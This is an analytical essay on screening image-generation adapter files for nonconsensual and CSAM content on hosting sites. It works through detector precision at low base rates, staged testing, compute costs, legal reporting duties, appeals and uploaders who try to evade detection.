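Much of the pressure on hosting sites has come from payment companies. Civitai tightened its rules on real people in stages. In an early step, it demonetised content showing real people and made it harder to find (404 Media, *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*). In May 2025 it lost its card processor (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). That month it banned models designed to depict real people, which it attributed partly to new AI rules in the United States and Europe (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Tensor.Art, a similar site, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, also because of payment processors (404 Media, *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

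Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. They were probably easy to find, because they were almost always named after female celebrities or lesser-known internet personalities. But people uploaded some of the deleted models to Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" and "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A ban gives uploaders a reason to hide what they previously advertised, so records become less useful once a site starts to act on them.

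Civitai had a hash for every deleted file, and Wagner and Cetinić gave 404 Media a list of these hashes. An exact copy has the same hash whatever its name, so Hugging Face could have used such a list to block the copies with almost no effort. As with known CSAM models, a small change to the file would defeat this check, but the check would still stop people who re-upload unchanged files that another site has removed.

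In July 2025, Hugging Face told Transformer for the article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* that its team was always working to identify content that breaks its guidelines, including content that people report. The company did not respond when asked whether it was proactively searching for such models.

A year later, criticism of Hugging Face turned to Spaces, apps that run models in a web browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin's AI Forensics report, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), found evidence of moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited. Of the user requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The researchers caution that a language model made some of the judgements and that they did not examine private Spaces.

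In one of the tests, seven of nine popular image-editing Spaces undressed a woman in an image in response to a simple prompt. The summary of Moon's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026) presents this as a finding about "the majority of its models", but nine popular apps are weak evidence about all the files the site hosts. The result still had political consequences. A letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) questioned what, if anything, the company was doing to protect women and children. In France, the high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator and the police's online reporting service, as Loupia reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026).

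Spaces are easier to moderate than adapter files in one respect, because the app runs online and its operator can check each prompt and image, as any closed service can. Civitai also controls its own online generator, where it uses a form of concept erasure to prevent CSAM. Neither measure affects files that people have downloaded.

Sites seem to rely mainly on people to screen the model files themselves. Suriyakumar and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Civitai depends on users and outsiders to notify it of harmful models. Later that year, Qiu and colleagues described moderation on such sites as heavily reliant on what uploaders provide. Some organisations may be using Gaussian probing with Thorn, but Suriyakumar and colleagues named none.

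### One harmful file in a thousand

An automatic detector could examine every upload, but harmful files are probably rare, and even a good detector would then raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a site has 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are specialised in CSAM. These numbers are invented, because the real share is unknown. If π is the share of harmful files, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

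precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is 0.001. R is 1 if the detector catches every harmful file, as Gaussian probing did in its test on 126 CSAM adapters.

| False positive rate | Harmful files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.21% | 100 | 4,206 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Gaussian probing flagged 4.21% of safe FLUX adapters as CSAM. On the two older base models, it flagged less than 1% of safe adapters, so precision there would be somewhat better than 9%. If only 10 files in 100,000 were harmful, a 1% false positive rate would reduce precision to about 1%.

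A detector's precision can be much higher in a published test. The FLUX test had 74 CSAM adapters alongside about 1,000 others, so harmful files made up about 7% of the total. At the published error rates, about 64% to 80% of the CSAM flags would have been right. The same detector's precision would be 2% on the imaginary site, only because harmful files are rarer there.

The false positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct. By the formula for clean samples, a site would need to test about 3,000 harmless adapters without a false flag to show a rate this low. That is about three times as many as the CSAM test had for each base model.

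### Why the AUROC and the labels can mislead

The AUROC does not reveal this problem, because two detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently on a site. A detector that scores every harmful adapter above 99% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 1% has an AUROC of 0.99, yet the site would have to accept 999 false flags to catch any harmful files.

A second detector might score 99 of the 100 harmful adapters above every harmless one and the last harmful adapter below them all. Its AUROC would also be 0.99, but it could catch 99 harmful adapters without flagging a harmless one. A site should therefore check recall at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, before AUROC.

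Wrong labels make such low rates hard to measure. The labels Suriyakumar and colleagues gave their Civitai adapters mostly reflect how uploaders presented the files rather than what the files were trained on. The researchers call the adult-content labels on hosting sites noisy because many adapters labelled as safe specialise in adult content.

Suppose a perfect detector examines 1,000 adapters labelled harmless, one of which is actually harmful. The detector correctly flags that adapter, but the wrong label makes this count as a false positive. The measured false positive rate is then 0.1%, the highest the site could tolerate.

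Wrong labels in the training data can have the opposite effect. If a few harmful adapters are labelled "harmless", the classifier may learn to pass others like them. The test will not reveal this if its labels contain the same mistake, because each missed adapter will count as a correct decision. Before relying on the error rates, a site should have people recheck the test cases where the detector and the label disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. For suspected CSAM, only an authorised organisation could do this fully.

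### What each test costs

Published timings are incomplete and come from different hardware, so they support only a rough comparison.

Reading the weights takes by far the least computation of any test. Africa and colleagues published no timings, but at the speed Han and colleagues reported for a similar calculation, checking the 16 layers of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapter would take less than 0.02 seconds, which may be less time than loading the file from disk.

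The time needed to run activations depends on the number of probes. An adapter requires 30,720 passes through the network with 1,024 probes, but only 120 with four. Suriyakumar and colleagues did not publish timings either, so the table assumes 20 passes a second. FLUX would be slower because it is a much larger model.

For the other methods, Yuan and colleagues timed checks for one named celebrity on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

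| Test | Time per adapter | 100,000 adapters on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | Under 0.02 seconds | Under half an hour |
| Activations, 4 probes | 6 seconds (assumed speed) | 7 days |
| Generating images from captions | 75 seconds | 87 days |
| Denoising error (PAIA) | 483 seconds | 1.5 years |
| Prompt recovery (PEZ), then generating images | 1,162 seconds | 3.7 years |
| Activations, 1,024 probes | 26 minutes (assumed speed) | 4.9 years |

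The first two methods, reading weights and recording activations, can test for a whole category at once, while the times for generation and denoising error are for checking one name. PAIA checks further names on the same adapter much faster, though. SCOPE, which searches for an undisclosed concept, isn't in the table because it has no published running time.

A large site could divide any of this work among many machines, but adding human reviewers is harder. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, the 4,306 flags at a false positive rate of 4.21% would take about 18 weeks of full-time work, nearly all of it spent on harmless files. A test that needs more computation could easily be worth running if it removes most of the false flags.

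### Passing files from one test to the next

The obvious solution is to run a test that uses little compute on every upload and a more compute-intensive one on the uploads it flags. Africa and colleagues similarly suggest reading weights as one layer of moderation, alongside checks of the record and hash matching.

In an invented example, the weight test catches 95% of harmful files and flags 5% of harmless ones. Of the 100,000 adapters, it flags 95 harmful and 4,995 harmless ones. The site then runs Gaussian probing on these 5,090 files, with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. If the two tests make independent mistakes, about 90 harmful and 50 harmless files remain flagged, so precision is 64%. Probing only the 5,090 files takes about 90 days on one machine, compared with 4.9 years for all 100,000.

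This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two tests make errors independently. Both tests might flag an adapter that a parent trained on photographs of their own child, and for the same reason. If the second test flagged 10% of the harmless files that reached it, instead of 1%, about 500 harmless files would remain and precision would fall to 15%.

Combining the two methods greatly reduced the errors on harmless categories, which is some evidence that they make different mistakes. But Africa and colleagues ran both methods on every adapter in that experiment, so they didn't measure how well Gaussian probing sorts files that a weight test has already flagged, which are likely to be harder than average. A site could measure this on harmless adapters before relying on the methods in sequence.

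Testing in stages also lets some harmful files through. In the example, the first test misses five, so they never reach the second. A lower threshold for the first test would catch some of these but send more files to the second. The site can't easily find the missed files by random checks, because with five among 94,910 unflagged files, it would have to check about 43,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. A better check would be for an authorised organisation to run the whole sequence on CSAM adapters it already holds.

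For a concept that is lawful to generate, such as a film character or a celebrity's ordinary likeness, the last stage can include generating images. SCOPE could propose a prompt for an adapter with a suspiciously empty record, and a moderator could look at the images the adapter produces. Qiu and colleagues intend this output to support a reviewer, not to decide enforcement by itself. When a complaint names a person or character, the site should skip the early stages because it already knows which file to examine and what to look for. It can then ask the complainant for pictures and run PAIA.

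### When nobody may check the flag

If an ordinary site suspects that an adapter involves CSAM, it has to stop the screening sequence before generating any images. It can still withhold the adapter from the public while it gathers other evidence, because a private company can generally decline to publish a file under its own terms without proving that the file is illegal.

A reviewer can read the training captions, look at the account's other uploads and compare the file's hash with those of known harmful models. The site can also run a second detector or the part of SCOPE that produces a list of words without images. Opening the sample images needs more care because they may be CSAM, which a site may access only in limited cases. Agreement among these checks strengthens the suspicion but does not directly prove what the adapter can generate.

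US law requires online services to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC when they become aware of it. A flag alone probably doesn't create a duty to report, because an adapter isn't an image and a detector with a precision of 2% gives little reason to believe that any particular flagged file is illegal. A site may still choose to report a flagged file, but sending every flag automatically could repeat the problem with Amazon's million reports, which contained too little information to act on.

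A useful report would identify the file and the uploader, include the training record, and state which detectors flagged the adapter and how often those detectors are wrong. In the United States, the police may generate CSAM as part of an investigation, so they could then test the adapter directly. British sites may eventually be able to use authorised testers.

The site also has to decide whether to keep the file, since deleting it could destroy evidence of a crime. But keeping it could become an offence in England and Wales once the Crime and Policing Act's ban on such adapters is in force, unless the site could prove that it kept the file to help prevent or investigate crime. It would be safer to agree a procedure with the police beforehand, including how long to hold a file and who can open it, than to decide each case alone.

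The site may never learn whether it flagged an adapter correctly, because police often can't discuss an investigation. It would then know how many adapters it blocked but not how many of them were harmful, so it could not calculate the detector's precision from its own records.

### Appeals

At a precision of 2%, 98 of every 100 flagged uploaders have done nothing wrong, so they need a way to challenge the decision. A site should require more evidence for actions that would do more harm if the detector was wrong. A single automatic flag may justify holding a cartoon adapter for a day, since a mistake there does little harm. Wrongly closing an account does more, and telling the police that someone has made CSAM could ruin an innocent person's life, so a single automatic flag isn't enough for that accusation.

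In an ordinary dispute, the uploader could clear the adapter by showing the site the training pictures. For example, an illustrator might send the original drawings used to train an adapter if the site had mistaken the character in them for a film studio's. The site could also train a new adapter on those pictures, using the logged settings, and check whether its weights resemble those of the uploaded adapter.

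A site that suspects CSAM should not ask the uploader for training pictures, because if the suspicion is correct, the request invites the uploader to send abuse images. A second reviewer could instead recheck the record and run a detector that was not used in the original decision. If doubt remains, the site can keep the file off its pages without treating the uploader as guilty.

If the site publishes how many flags it overturns on appeal, and for what kinds of content, people can also check whether screening is drifting towards censorship. They still couldn't calculate the false positive rate from these figures, because some innocent uploaders won't appeal, and guilty ones may rarely appeal because they don't want the attention.

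The site may also want to retrain the detector on successful appeals. A dishonest uploader who wins an appeal would then add a wrong label to the training data, so the site should retrain only on cases that someone has verified independently.

### Uploaders who adapt to the detector

An uploader can learn about a detector from the site's decisions, because each decision to publish or block a file shows which side of the threshold the file fell on. Repeated attempts can also succeed against a detector with 95% recall on single files. If every altered version of a harmful adapter had an independent 5% chance of passing, 14 attempts would give the uploader about an even chance of getting one through, and 45 would give a 90% chance.

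The site can make this harder by limiting how often a new account may upload, delaying its decisions, and comparing each file with earlier ones from the same account. A string of nearly identical adapters is suspicious even if the last one passes. Using several detectors also helps, because a change that evades one may not evade another, and the uploader doesn't know which one flagged the file. An honest uploader who appeals should learn which rule the site applied, but doesn't need the score or the layer names.

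By withholding some evasion methods, Africa and colleagues avoid helping uploaders but also prevent most sites from testing their detectors against those methods. If several sites shared a detector, uploaders would find it harder to move a blocked file from one site to another, but a leaked copy would let them test ways to evade it in private. Authorised researchers could share evasion methods and fixes with the sites confidentially, as Suriyakumar and colleagues ask people to do for Gaussian probing.

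A site will also have to screen old files again when it improves a detector. The weight test uses 58,368 numbers from a FLUX adapter, or about 230 kilobytes at four bytes each, so the site could store the numbers for 100,000 adapters in about 23 gigabytes. It could then apply a new classifier to all of them without opening the original files. If an adapter that passed the earlier classifier failed the new one, the site could withdraw it, but not the copies already downloaded.

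Stricter screening may also drive uploaders to sites that don't screen, or to private exchanges where files have no descriptions. Africa and colleagues point out that reading weights would still work there, because it needs only the file and a detector for the right base model. Police could use it to sort through thousands of adapters on a seized computer, then test the most suspicious ones directly where the law allows.
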